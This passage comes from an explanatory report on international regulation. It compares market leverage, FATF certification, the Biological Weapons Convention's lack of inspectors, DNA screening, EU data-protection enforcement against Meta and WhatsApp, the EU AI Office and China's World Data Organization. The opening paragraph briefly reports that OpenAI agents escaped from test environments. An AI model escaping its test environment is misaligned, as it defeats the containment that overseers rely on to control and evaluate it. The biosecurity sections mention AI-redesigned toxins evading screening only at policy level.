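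Countries without chip industries can still use access to their markets as leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises an essay in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits. Trager likewise thinks the body would be worth having without the United States and China, since American and Chinese companies want to sell in Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf. This seems right for products on sale, but market conditions would not reach a model that a company uses only internally, and the OpenAI agents escaped from test environments rather than from a product.

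### Rules for countries without a seat

If about 200 jurisdictions apply the FATF's standards and it has 40 members, roughly four in five have no vote of their own on the rules they follow. An AI body could easily have the same problem. The Global Partnership on AI, a forum of 46 countries, is supposedly open to all, but Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* objects that countries must first endorse principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, even if they had no part in writing them. The Toda Peace Institute wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central role in setting standards, and would give the power to certify to a body with legitimacy beyond any single coalition.

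Defenders of certification can reply that the unfairness is avoidable. If the body published its criteria and admitted every country that met them, a country would know what it had to do to join and, once it had joined, could help change the rules.

The FATF meets the second condition much better than the first. It publishes its standards and review method, and it gives grey-listed governments a list of things to fix. In October 2024 it also changed its listing criteria to focus on richer countries and larger financial sectors, after complaints that it mostly listed poor countries. But a country can't join just by complying, because existing members decide whom to admit. Non-members take part through regional bodies that run their own reviews. Kenya, Nigeria and Jamaica have attended FATF meetings as guests (FATF, 2025), but guests don't have a member's say in decisions. The section "Checks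 that keep an international regulator accountable" covers whether a listed country can appeal.

Published criteria would also help less with AI. Trager wants the body to update its standards as soon as new incidents occur, so a country outside the core group might have to rewrite its laws repeatedly to keep up with decisions it had no part in.

Opening the core group to every country would probably slow it down and weaken its standards. Trager's body could move quickly because few governments would have to agree. All 194 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but Perfil reports that they have applied it unevenly. A compromise is to reserve some seats for countries without leading AI companies, as Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, along with seats for technical experts and civil society. Those members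 could object before a standard took effect, but the countries that make the chips would still decide whether to withhold them.

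## Biotechnology: a weapons ban without inspectors

Trager's certifying body would at least judge whether each country's laws met a common standard. No organization does this for biological weapons, although nearly every government has promised not to make them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and has 189 member states, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026), but it has no inspectors.

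### What the convention bans

Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification for" peaceful uses such as making vaccines. *The vital importance of a web of prevention* calls this a "general purpose criterion", meaning that the purpose of the work decides whether it is legal. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The ban covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applies to organisms nobody had imagined when governments signed it in 1972, including any that AI designs.

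The convention's only permanent staff is the Implementation Support Unit, which has four posts in the UN's disarmament office in Geneva. The unit helps to run meetings and collects the reports that members are supposed to file each year on subjects such as high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and biodefence programmes. Nobody checks these reports. By 9 December 2025, a record 117 members had filed one that year, according to *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (Guthrie, 2025), one of a series of daily reports on the convention's meetings.

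The Soviet Union took advantage of the lack of inspectors. Although it was one of the convention's three main sponsors, it ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme after joining, as Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

A member that suspects another of breaking the convention can ask it for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. But the convention does not say how to investigate a complaint, as *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* explains. Only Russia has ever asked the Council to investigate. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme on Ukrainian territory. China voted with Russia for an investigation, the United States, the UK and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate a suspected attack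 with biological weapons, but this power, which dates from 1987, does not cover secret production.

### The protocol that collapsed in 2001

In 1995, members began negotiating a protocol with binding checks. By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had reduced a 343-page draft full of disputed wording to a 218-page compromise. It would have created a permanent organisation with its own inspectors. States would have declared certain facilities, inspectors would have made routine "transparency visits" to some of them, and a member could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation.

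On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the protocol text "even with changes". The most substantial objection in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) was the number of relevant sites. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, he said, and they often opened, closed or moved. He argued that the protocol could therefore cover only an almost random selection of sites, that inspectors would visit only a random sample of those, and that most visits would take place in the countries least likely to be cheating.

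Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 500 of them and receives 50 visits a year. If a weapons programme were equally likely to be at any site, inspectors would have a 50/10,000, or 0.5%, chance of visiting it each year. Under the rule that a state keeps its promise when p ≥ g/(g + L), the loss from being caught (L) would have to be at least 199 times the gain from cheating (g). The chance of detection would be even lower than 0.5%, because inspectors might not recognise a weapons programme when they saw one, and a sensible cheat would use an undeclared site, which they would never visit.

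This is a strong argument against relying on routine visits but a weaker one against the whole protocol, because investigations requested by a member could have reached undeclared sites. Mahley replied that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not yield useful, accurate or complete information.

The other main American objection was about secrecy. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and Mahley thought inspections would put both that programme and companies' commercial secrets at risk. Even a factory's layout might help a competitor. A company that used all the protocol's protections might look as if it had something to hide, and it could lose business over a false accusation before anyone disproved it.

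Drug companies had made similar complaints for years. A badly handled official visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994 had made them warier of foreign inspectors. Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that industry groups opposed scheduled visits as useless. Industry officials said a weapons maker would know the date well in advance and could quickly flush its equipment with bleach. But the draft tried to protect companies. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2016), a government could take any steps it thought necessary to keep information confidential, provided it made every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in another way.

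The industry's influence is hard to separate from the government's own interests, since the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had secrets to protect. Not everyone in industry thought inspection was hopeless. CSIS (2004), a Washington think tank, brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections. They were testing the belief of earlier industry experts that inspectors could monitor the ban effectively without exposing trade or defence secrets.

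Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at the talks that refused to support the protocol. Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on biological weapons in Clinton's White House, replied that the administration would have "embraced" the protocol. Agreement was not certain even without the American refusal. Mahley quoted other delegations that wanted to delete the protection for commercial secrets and to dissolve export controls once the protocol took effect. The group worked by consensus, so any of them could have blocked agreement as the United States did.

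### Why inspectors can't count microbes

The IAEA's accounting formula works because uranium does not multiply. Bacteria do. If a culture starts with N₀ cells and doubles every d hours, then after t hours, while food and space last, it contains

N = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

A cell that divides every half hour can become about a trillion cells in 20 hours. A government can therefore declare all but one vial of its stock and regrow as much as it likes from that vial. This means even tiny quantities matter, whereas the IAEA can concentrate on losses of nuclear material large enough for a bomb.

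Equipment is also weak evidence of a weapons programme, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for weapons, vaccines or industrial enzymes. NTI, an American security organisation, points out that any nation with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the potential to make biological weapons. Around 2000 a Pentagon project called Bacchus tested this by building a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts and using it to make only harmless bacteria.

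Bacchus also shows how hard it is to judge intent. American officials considered it defensive, because they wanted to know whether a terrorist could do the same without being noticed. If inspectors had found such a factory in Iran, few people in Washington would have accepted that explanation. An inspector would have to infer the purpose from the secrecy, the quantities and any tests of spraying equipment. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task, because a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement breaks it by hiding enriched uranium, whatever the uranium was for.

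The OPCW has shown that inspectors can police a dual-use industry when its plants are recognisable. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals of concern, and companies make the ingredients of nerve agents in a limited number of plants, with equipment that can withstand toxic and corrosive substances. Mahley explained that governments could therefore agree to declare all such plants, and that failure to declare one would itself be suspicious.

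| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | IAEA | OPCW | None |
| What inspectors can count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Tonnes of listed chemicals | Very little, because a few cells can replace a stock |
| What gives a site away | Reactors and enrichment plants | Equipment for toxic, corrosive ingredients | Often nothing |
| What a clean-up leaves behind | Traces that last for years | Residues that can last for years | Perhaps very little |

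The OPCW inspects about 240 industrial sites in a normal year, and in 2023 it confirmed that members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared. It has done less well against concealment. Syria joined in 2013, gave up its declared stockpile and went on using chemical weapons. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. A biological inspectorate would have the same political difficulty, and its inspectors would have much less to look for.

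Still, determined inspectors can sometimes succeed by tracking supplies when they cannot count the bacteria themselves. In the 1990s, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use and could not account for tonnes of it. In 1995 Iraq admitted having made biological agents for weapons. But the inspectors had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country, and no government is likely to accept such powers voluntarily.

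### Kazakhstan's proposed agency

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety at the UN in September 2020, during the Covid pandemic. The proposal has since changed a good deal. Kazakhstan's *Updated concept paper on an International Agency for Biological Security (IABS)* (2024) replaces "safety", which suggests preventing accidents, with "security", which includes preventing theft and misuse. (Kazakh and Russian use one word for both.)

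The agency would take over the Support Unit's work on annual reports, along with the money and staff assigned to it. It would run a fund and a database to help poorer countries with equipment and training, host a panel of scientific advisers, and coordinate emergency aid to a member that said it had suffered a biological attack. Under the present rules, that aid may have to wait for a Security Council decision.

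Kazakhstan expects negotiations on verification to take time, so it suggests that members agree in principle to give the job to the agency and settle the details later. Its precedent is the NPT, which assigned safeguards to an IAEA that already existed. The agency would therefore begin on the lowest rungs of the ladder of powers, with advice and aid, and might later carry out inspections.

Tokayev originally wanted the agency to answer to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could have used its veto to shield itself or an ally. The 2024 paper responds to this objection by basing the agency on the convention and leaving oversight to the convention's members. The agency would report every year to the General Assembly, and to the Security Council when international peace was at stake. Kazakhstan set out the agency's structure in a separate draft statute of 24 articles.

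The Trench's *Biological weapons*, by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, describes how other governments reacted. In November 2024 the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted without a vote a Kazakh resolution that mentioned the agency, but the EU thought it premature to endorse one solution. The United States said it envisioned a "self-governing organization" with a different mandate from the existing health bodies. Singapore wanted the body to investigate possible violations without outside interference. Some of these reservations concerned the older version of the plan.

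Zanders argues that the draft statute is too detailed too early, because members have not yet agreed what the body would do. They are instead building separate pieces, such as a scientific advisory mechanism, which they would have to combine into an institution later. Zanders suggests that Kazakhstan turn its plan into a test bed, with researchers drafting and comparing designs outside the negotiations. This seems sensible, although states could easily ignore a plan they don't have to negotiate.

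### The American plan for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise after more than two decades of American resistance to verification. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) found little substance in it. The passage took less than two minutes, and the White House published no accompanying plan.

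At a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect attacks early and screen DNA orders. He said AI might "possibly" support verification measures, and closed by calling for "new thinking" on them without connecting it to AI.

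Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* proposes using software to translate and compare the annual reports, then check them against budgets, patents, purchases and scientific papers. A sudden rise in purchases for work on dangerous microbes, or a busy laboratory that abruptly stopped publishing, might be a reason to ask questions. Human analysts would review the results, and the government concerned could reply before anyone took the matter further. This could work without on-site inspections, which many governments resist.

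The shortage of public data is a serious limitation. Governments had marked 74 of the 113 annual reports that the Georgetown article counts as restricted. A system that used only public reports would have 39, covering about a fifth of the convention's members. Its results would also raise more questions about countries that publish their reports than about those that restrict them, which gives governments a reason to publish less.

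Most of the countries flagged would be honest even if the software were fairly good. Suppose three of the 189 members are cheating, and the system flags two of them but also flags 10% of the honest ones. About 19 of its 21 alerts would then be false. That may be tolerable if an alert leads to a polite question, but it would be disastrous if an alert counted as a finding of guilt.

Nobody has settled who would run the system. The United States could combine the public data with its own intelligence, but other governments would be unlikely to trust an American system to judge them, and few would give it their restricted reports. Guthrie points out that if members shared the system, any classified information in its training data might leak, and doubts that governments would trust conclusions whose origin nobody could explain. The Georgetown article recommends a voluntary one-year trial with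 reports and public data, which would at least show whether the alerts were useful.

### Stalemate in Geneva

Since 2022 a working group under the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer has been trying to strengthen the convention. Its draft would set up a mechanism for scientific advice, another for technical aid, and a further group to discuss verification. The members hoped to finish by the end of 2025, the convention's fiftieth year in force.

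They met from 8 to 12 December 2025 and went through Meyer's 29-page draft paragraph by paragraph. By the end of the week they had reached page 21 and agreed on about half the text. Russia spoke more often than any other delegation, and Guthrie could not tell whether it cared about the wording or was trying to use up the time. Iran repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation agreed with it. The members' annual meeting was supposed to last three days but closed on the first. Russia objected to the rules for observers, as it had in the previous two years.

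Any member can block a decision, so a handful of the almost 190 member governments can stop the rest. Other governments are sometimes difficult too. In 2025, for instance, the United States objected to wording it had supported three years earlier about Chinese-backed ethical guidelines. China has been calling for a binding protocol with effective verification.

In 2026 the group made progress on its draft text. During a week of talks in August, members agreed that the scientific advisers would report every year, and they settled the section on annual national reports and most of the list of topics for the verification group, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end members had accepted 93.5% of the draft, at least informally, though all agreed text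 is provisional until they accept the whole. The remaining text includes some of the hardest questions, such as how far the new bodies must work by consensus. The United States also raised questions about the words "legally binding" in the passage on verification.

The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference that created the group, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Even an agreement would not bring inspectors soon. A conference in 2027 would have to approve the verification group, which might then report to another conference in 2032. Governments would be likely to negotiate a binding system only after that.

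### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

Governments have moved faster on natural outbreaks but have been even less willing to accept inspections. The World Health Organization's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. States that join it must improve how they detect and prevent outbreaks, strengthen their health systems, support research and help spread the production of medicines and vaccines across more regions. They have wide discretion over how they meet these obligations.

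The most specific part is a bargain in which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In return, drug companies that signed contracts with the WHO would aim to set aside 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they produce during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation.

Members left the details to an annex, and states can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* ("WHO reports progress in negotiations on pandemic agreement") counts nine rounds of talks since July 2025 without a result. The new target is May 2027. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries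 want users to have anonymous access to the sequences. Poorer countries object that nobody could then make a company share a vaccine it developed from those sequences. Anonymous access also seems bad for security, since nobody would know who had downloaded the genome of a new pandemic virus.

The agreement denies the WHO's staff, including its Director-General, "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national laws or policies. It specifies that they can't require travel bans, vaccine mandates or lockdowns, although opponents have claimed that it would let the WHO impose the last two. The agreement also has no inspectors or fines, and a state that never ratifies it has no duties under it.

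Critics have a somewhat better case against a separate instrument, the International Health Regulations. Amendments to the regulations bind every member that does not object in time, and most states had ten months to object to the 2024 changes. A government can therefore acquire duties by doing nothing, even if it voted against them. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025, claiming that they would allow the WHO to order lockdowns. But the Director-General's recommendations under the regulations are not binding, and a state can opt out of amendments, as the United States did. The United States has since left the WHO.

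Acting alone, the Director-General can only declare an emergency, which may influence governments and markets but binds no one. It therefore matters who advises on these declarations, a question that arose over influenza in 2009 (see "Capture by companies, by states and by an agency's own interests").

### Designed organisms and orders for DNA

AI is making it harder to rely on lists of known dangers. Samuel King and colleagues trained AI on millions of natural genomes, used it to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and made 16 that worked, according to the summaries in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The new viruses do not infect people, and a mixture of them overcame bacteria that had become resistant to a natural one, which could be medically useful. But in a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke wrote that AI can now compose viral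 genomes and that the governance to steer it safely does not exist.

The convention's ban covers newly designed organisms because it depends on purpose and applies to organisms of any origin. Lists of dangerous agents may miss a newly designed virus. AI might also help people with less training find and combine the information they need to make a weapon. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, published by the think tank CEPA, Lewis (2026) calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". States have not agreed a protocol in Geneva in a quarter of a century, so it is hard to argue that such an agreement could arrive in time.

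A more practical point to intervene is when a computer design is made into physical DNA. Most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, which can compare each sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. If something looks wrong, a specialist can review or refuse the order. Many of the largest companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members voluntarily follow a common screening procedure, but no international body supervises them.

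AI can help toxins evade this screening, but it can also improve the screening. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its makers updated it, the software caught on average about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. The Georgetown article suggests using AI to predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do instead of looking for a match.

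A buyer can evade DNA screening by finding one careless supplier. Trager's trade restrictions for AI could work if members controlled enough of the market, but if DNA suppliers with 90% of the market screened every order, a determined buyer could still go to the other 10%. Laboratories can also buy machines that make short stretches of DNA in-house, so a rule has to cover the makers of those machines as well.

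National law could close part of the gap, but American policy has weakened. A 2024 policy required suppliers to check whether customers might misuse their products. Trump ordered a replacement by August 2025, but it had still not appeared a year later, according to the Russian technology site iXBT, summarising a Washington Post report. The White House biosecurity team, which had about 30 people at the end of Biden's presidency, had also shrunk, and at times the administration had no full-time biosecurity official. Even a strict American rule would not bind a foreign supplier with no American customers. An international standard could reach such companies without laboratory inspections if governments refused imports from suppliers that did not screen.

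## Data: the binding powers of European regulators

No global body can compel a company to act, so a rule that DNA suppliers must screen their orders would depend on governments to enforce it. The European Union can compel companies. Its law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied directly in every member state since 2018, and a board of regulators can overrule a national regulator. This is supranational authority in the strict sense, because the overruled regulator must carry out a decision it opposed.

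### How a cross-border case works

A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one regulator, known as the lead authority, in the country where it has its European head office. For Meta, Google and TikTok this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other national regulators the case concerns, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority does not accept their objections, it must refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which consists mainly of the heads of the national regulators.

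The timetable in the EDPB's *Binding Decision 1/2023 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2023) makes deadlock unlikely. The Board has one month, or two in a complex case, to reach a decision by a two-thirds majority. If it fails, it can decide by a simple majority during the next two weeks. The lead authority then has a month to issue a final decision that follows the Board's. By contrast, any member of the Biological Weapons Convention can block a decision indefinitely.

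The procedure combines delegation with an unusual kind of pooling, in which regulators can outvote each other on the Board and the GDPR forbids them to take instructions from their governments. They can rule only on the points to which someone objected, so a lenient draft stands if nobody objects.

### Meta's transfers to the United States

In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that American law did not adequately protect Europeans' data from American intelligence agencies. Companies could still send data to the United States under standard contract terms, but only if they made up for the weak protection there. Meta went on transferring European Facebook users' data under such terms.

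The Irish regulator opened an inquiry in August 2020. Meta challenged it in an Irish court and lost in May 2021. The regulator then took comments from Meta, the American government and Max Schrems, the Austrian campaigner who had first complained in 2013.

In its draft of July 2022, the Irish regulator found that the transfers were illegal and proposed to suspend them, but not to fine Meta. It argued that a fine would deter no more than a suspension alone and would be disproportionate, because Meta had acted in good faith while the law was unclear. It also thought that making Meta return or delete all the data it had already sent would be excessive.

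The other regulators agreed on the breach and the suspension. But the Austrian, French, German and Spanish regulators also wanted a fine, and the French and German regulators wanted an order covering the data already in the United States. The Irish regulator held to its draft and referred the dispute to the Board in January 2023.

On 13 April the Board sided with the objectors, mainly to deter violations. The GDPR already required Meta to stop illegal transfers, so a company that faced only an order to stop would risk nothing by continuing until it was caught. Such an order makes L, the loss from being caught, zero in the inequality p ≥ g/(g + L). The threshold is then 1, so the company has a reason to comply only if detection is certain.

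Meta had argued that it could not offer Facebook in Europe without the transfers. The Board replied that a business model must adapt to the law. It also took the argument as a sign that much of Meta's European profit came from the breach, and therefore as a reason for a larger fine.

| | Irish draft, July 2022 | Board, April 2023 | Final Irish decision, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future transfers | Suspend | Not in dispute | Suspend within five months |
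| Fine | None | Compulsory, with a starting point between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum | €1.2 billion |
| Data already in the United States | No order | Stop the illegal processing, including storage, within six months | As the Board ordered |

The legal maximum for this kind of breach is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Meta's 2022 revenue was about $117 billion (roughly €111 billion), so the maximum was about €4.4 billion and the starting point had to be at least €0.9 billion. The Irish regulator still set the exact amount, and chose a figure towards the lower end. The fine was the largest ever under the GDPR, according to the EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023). In September 2026 it was still the largest the Irish regulator had imposed, according to Journal du Net's *La Commission irlandaise pour la protection des données inflige à Google*.

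The suspension had much less effect than the size of the fine might suggest. In July 2023, before the suspension was due to begin, the European Commission, the EU's executive, accepted new American privacy safeguards as adequate, so Meta could lawfully continue its transfers. The regulators could bind one of the world's largest companies, but the Commission, which has wider political responsibilities, could change the legal position on which their order rested.

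### Whether a company can sue the Board

WhatsApp, another Meta company, tested whether a company can take the Board to court. The Irish regulator found that WhatsApp told people too little about how it used their data, and first proposed a fine of €30–50 million, according to UNN's *EU's top court allows WhatsApp to appeal multi-million privacy fines* (2026). Other regulators objected, and the fine rose to €225 million after a binding decision from the Board in 2021.

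In December 2022 the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, refused to hear WhatsApp's request to annul the Board's decision. It regarded that decision as an intermediate step and said WhatsApp could challenge only the final Irish decision, before a national court. An Irish judge would then have reviewed conclusions that the Irish regulator had no power to change, although the judge could have referred questions about them to the Court of Justice.

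*Challenging European Data Protection Board decisions* (Healy and Hunt, 2026) sets out the arguments on appeal. To sue, WhatsApp had to show that the Board's decision directly changed its legal position and left the Irish regulator no discretion in applying it. The Board said that its decision bound only the national regulators and that the Irish one still had some discretion. WhatsApp said that the Board had already settled the important questions, including whether to raise the fine.

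On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union found in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) that WhatsApp had met both conditions and so had the right to sue. The court did not rule on the fine, and it sent the case back to the General Court, which must decide whether WhatsApp broke the law. No judgment on that question had emerged by early December 2026.

*WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the company had called the Board an "unelected authority". The judgment partly answers that complaint, because a company can now ask judges to examine the Board's reasoning directly. But the judgment came four and a half years after the Board's decision. It also unblocked Meta's challenge to the €1.2 billion fine, according to Newman's *Meta's appeal against record-high GDPR fine unlocked after EU court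 ruling* (2026). In March 2025 an adviser to the Court counted at least ten other pending cases against the Board, nearly all of them about Meta.

### Fines that companies have not paid

The Irish regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million, less than half of 1%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Companies do not have to pay until a court confirms the fine. All but two of the regulator's completed investigations of large technology companies have led to lengthy legal challenges, according to Foo and Halpin's *EU top court backs WhatsApp challenge to increased €225m privacy fine* (2026).

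Investigations are also slow. Consumer groups complained about Google's location tracking in November 2018, and Ireland took the lead on the case in July 2019. It circulated a draft decision in August 2023 and fined Google €403 million in September 2026, nearly eight years after the complaints. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that late enforcement can do as much harm as no enforcement (Newsbeast, *«Καμπάνα» 403 εκατ. ευρώ στην Google για παρακολούθηση τοποθεσίας των χρηστών*, 2026).

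Delay weakens the deterrent effect of a fine even if the company eventually pays it. Suppose a company can earn 8% a year on its money and pays a €100 million fine eight years after the breach, without interest. It could cover the fine by setting aside about €54 million at the time of the breach. If the courts reduce or annul the fine, the company loses even less.

In 2023 the Board used the GDPR's faster procedure for urgent cases to stop Meta from processing personal data for targeted advertising on the legal grounds the company was then using. Meta is challenging that decision as well. Courts can also undo regulators' orders. In June 2026 the Irish regulator was reconsidering its ban on TikTok's data transfers after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

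These delays arise partly because companies can defend themselves, which any regulator with this much power ought to allow. But an AI regulator might have to stop a dangerous system within days. It would need the power to issue an order immediately and defend it in court afterwards, with compensation for the company if the order proved unjustified.

### The AI Office

The EU gave more centralised powers to the regulator of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. Under the AI Act of 2024, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises the makers of these models itself, with no lead country.

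The makers' duties began on 2 August 2025 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). Every maker must document its model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The maker of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

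The Act delayed the Commission's power to enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, examine a model and order its maker to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a maker up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the limit would be €600 million. Makers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

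The EU amended the Act just before those powers began, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed many of the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to 2027 and 2028. These are separate from the rules for makers of general-purpose models.

The amendments also made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, would come under the AI Office, while a bank's own chatbot built on an OpenAI model would normally stay with a national regulator. The Office also gained powers over some AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

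Having a single supervisor, the AI Office, avoids the long disputes between regulators that slowed the WhatsApp and Meta cases, and prevents countries from attracting AI companies by supervising them leniently. But the Office lacks the independence that the GDPR guarantees to national data regulators. Its officials answer to commissioners, who propose new technology laws and negotiate trade with the United States, where most of the companies it supervises are based. Elected politicians have more control over the Office, though, because the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. The Court of Justice can also cancel or change a fine.

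### What a global regulator would be missing

European regulators can order companies to act because EU regulations bind companies directly. The Irish regulator could apply the GDPR to Meta without the Irish parliament having to pass it again. Most treaties bind only governments, so a global body could fine OpenAI only if American law allowed it, or if the company had assets in a country that would enforce the fine.

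Shared courts are also hard to reproduce. National courts in the EU must follow the Court of Justice, and companies can sue EU bodies in that court. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that accept its jurisdiction, so a company like WhatsApp could not sue a global regulator there. A treaty can create a more suitable court. Under the UN's law of the sea convention, companies with seabed mining contracts can take disputes with the International Seabed Authority to a special chamber in Hamburg. But the United States has never joined that convention.

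Elected politicians can also correct European law fairly quickly. Companies and governments had complained that the technical standards for the AI Act were not ready. The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the final law to 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. It is debatable whether this was good lawmaking or successful lobbying (see "Capture by companies, by states and by an agency's own interests") and how much say voters really have in the EU (see "Technocracy: when experts decide questions of value"). But a global body would have no elected legislature, and amending a treaty can take decades. In 1999, IAEA members approved an enlargement of the agency's Board that has still not taken effect.

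The fourth advantage, a market that companies don't want to leave, would be the easiest for a global regulator to match. Europe brought in more than a fifth of Meta's revenue in 2022. If Meta had left, it would have lost that revenue every year to avoid a fine of at most 4% of its total revenue. The members of a global body could have an even larger market, particularly if the United States and China joined. But a company can stay in a market and still keep particular products out of it. In 2024 Meta withheld some new AI models from the EU, citing uncertainty about the EU's rules.

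The bargain behind the arrangement may be the hardest part to copy. Ireland accepts that other countries' regulators can outvote its own because it also gets access to the EU's single market and a vote on the EU's laws. A global version of the Board could give each AI company a lead regulator that the others could overrule, but the American regulator would be the lead for most of the important companies. The United States would have to accept being outvoted about its own industry in return for benefits it mostly already has. Smaller countries would have more to gain, so a regional body or a group of medium-sized markets is a more plausible imitator than the UN.

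### The World Data Organization

China's new data body, the World Data Organization, has none of these legal powers. Its members adopted a charter and elected a council at its first general meeting, in Beijing on 30 March 2026. Xinhua's *World Data Organization established in Beijing* (2026) describes it as non-governmental, non-profit and voluntary. According to SESEC's *World Data Organization Launches in Beijing as “WTO for Data”* (2026), it had more than 200 members from over 40 countries, and nearly 70% of the members were companies.

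The comparison with the World Trade Organization is misleading. Governments belong to the WTO under a treaty, and its panels can rule that a member has broken binding rules. The World Data Organization has no authority over governments. It is not an international organisation as Hooghe and colleagues define the term, because states did not create it by agreement among themselves. According to its charter, it will do research, collect countries' data rules, help companies comply with them, and provide training and certification. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that the organisation will also recommend standards. On the ladder of powers, it can advise, propose standards and certify those who ask.

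It might still influence how companies handle data. SESEC sees it as a way for China to promote its own standards and the principle of data sovereignty, under which each state controls the data within its borders. If Chinese customers began to ask suppliers for the organisation's certificates, foreign companies might find it convenient to get one. But a certificate would not protect a company from the Irish regulator, and governments could ignore the organisation's recommendations.

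## Technocracy: when experts decide questions of value

China's data organisation can recommend standards but can't make anyone follow them, so it matters fairly little who writes them. It would matter more who sets a binding limit on AI training. Under MIRI's draft treaty, experts would propose changes to the limit, and the United States and China could each block them. If a treaty instead let a panel of scientists set the limit, and no government could overrule the panel, companies in every member state would have to obey a number that no voter or parliament could change. Critics who warn of technocracy often have something like this in mind.

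### What makes a decision technocratic

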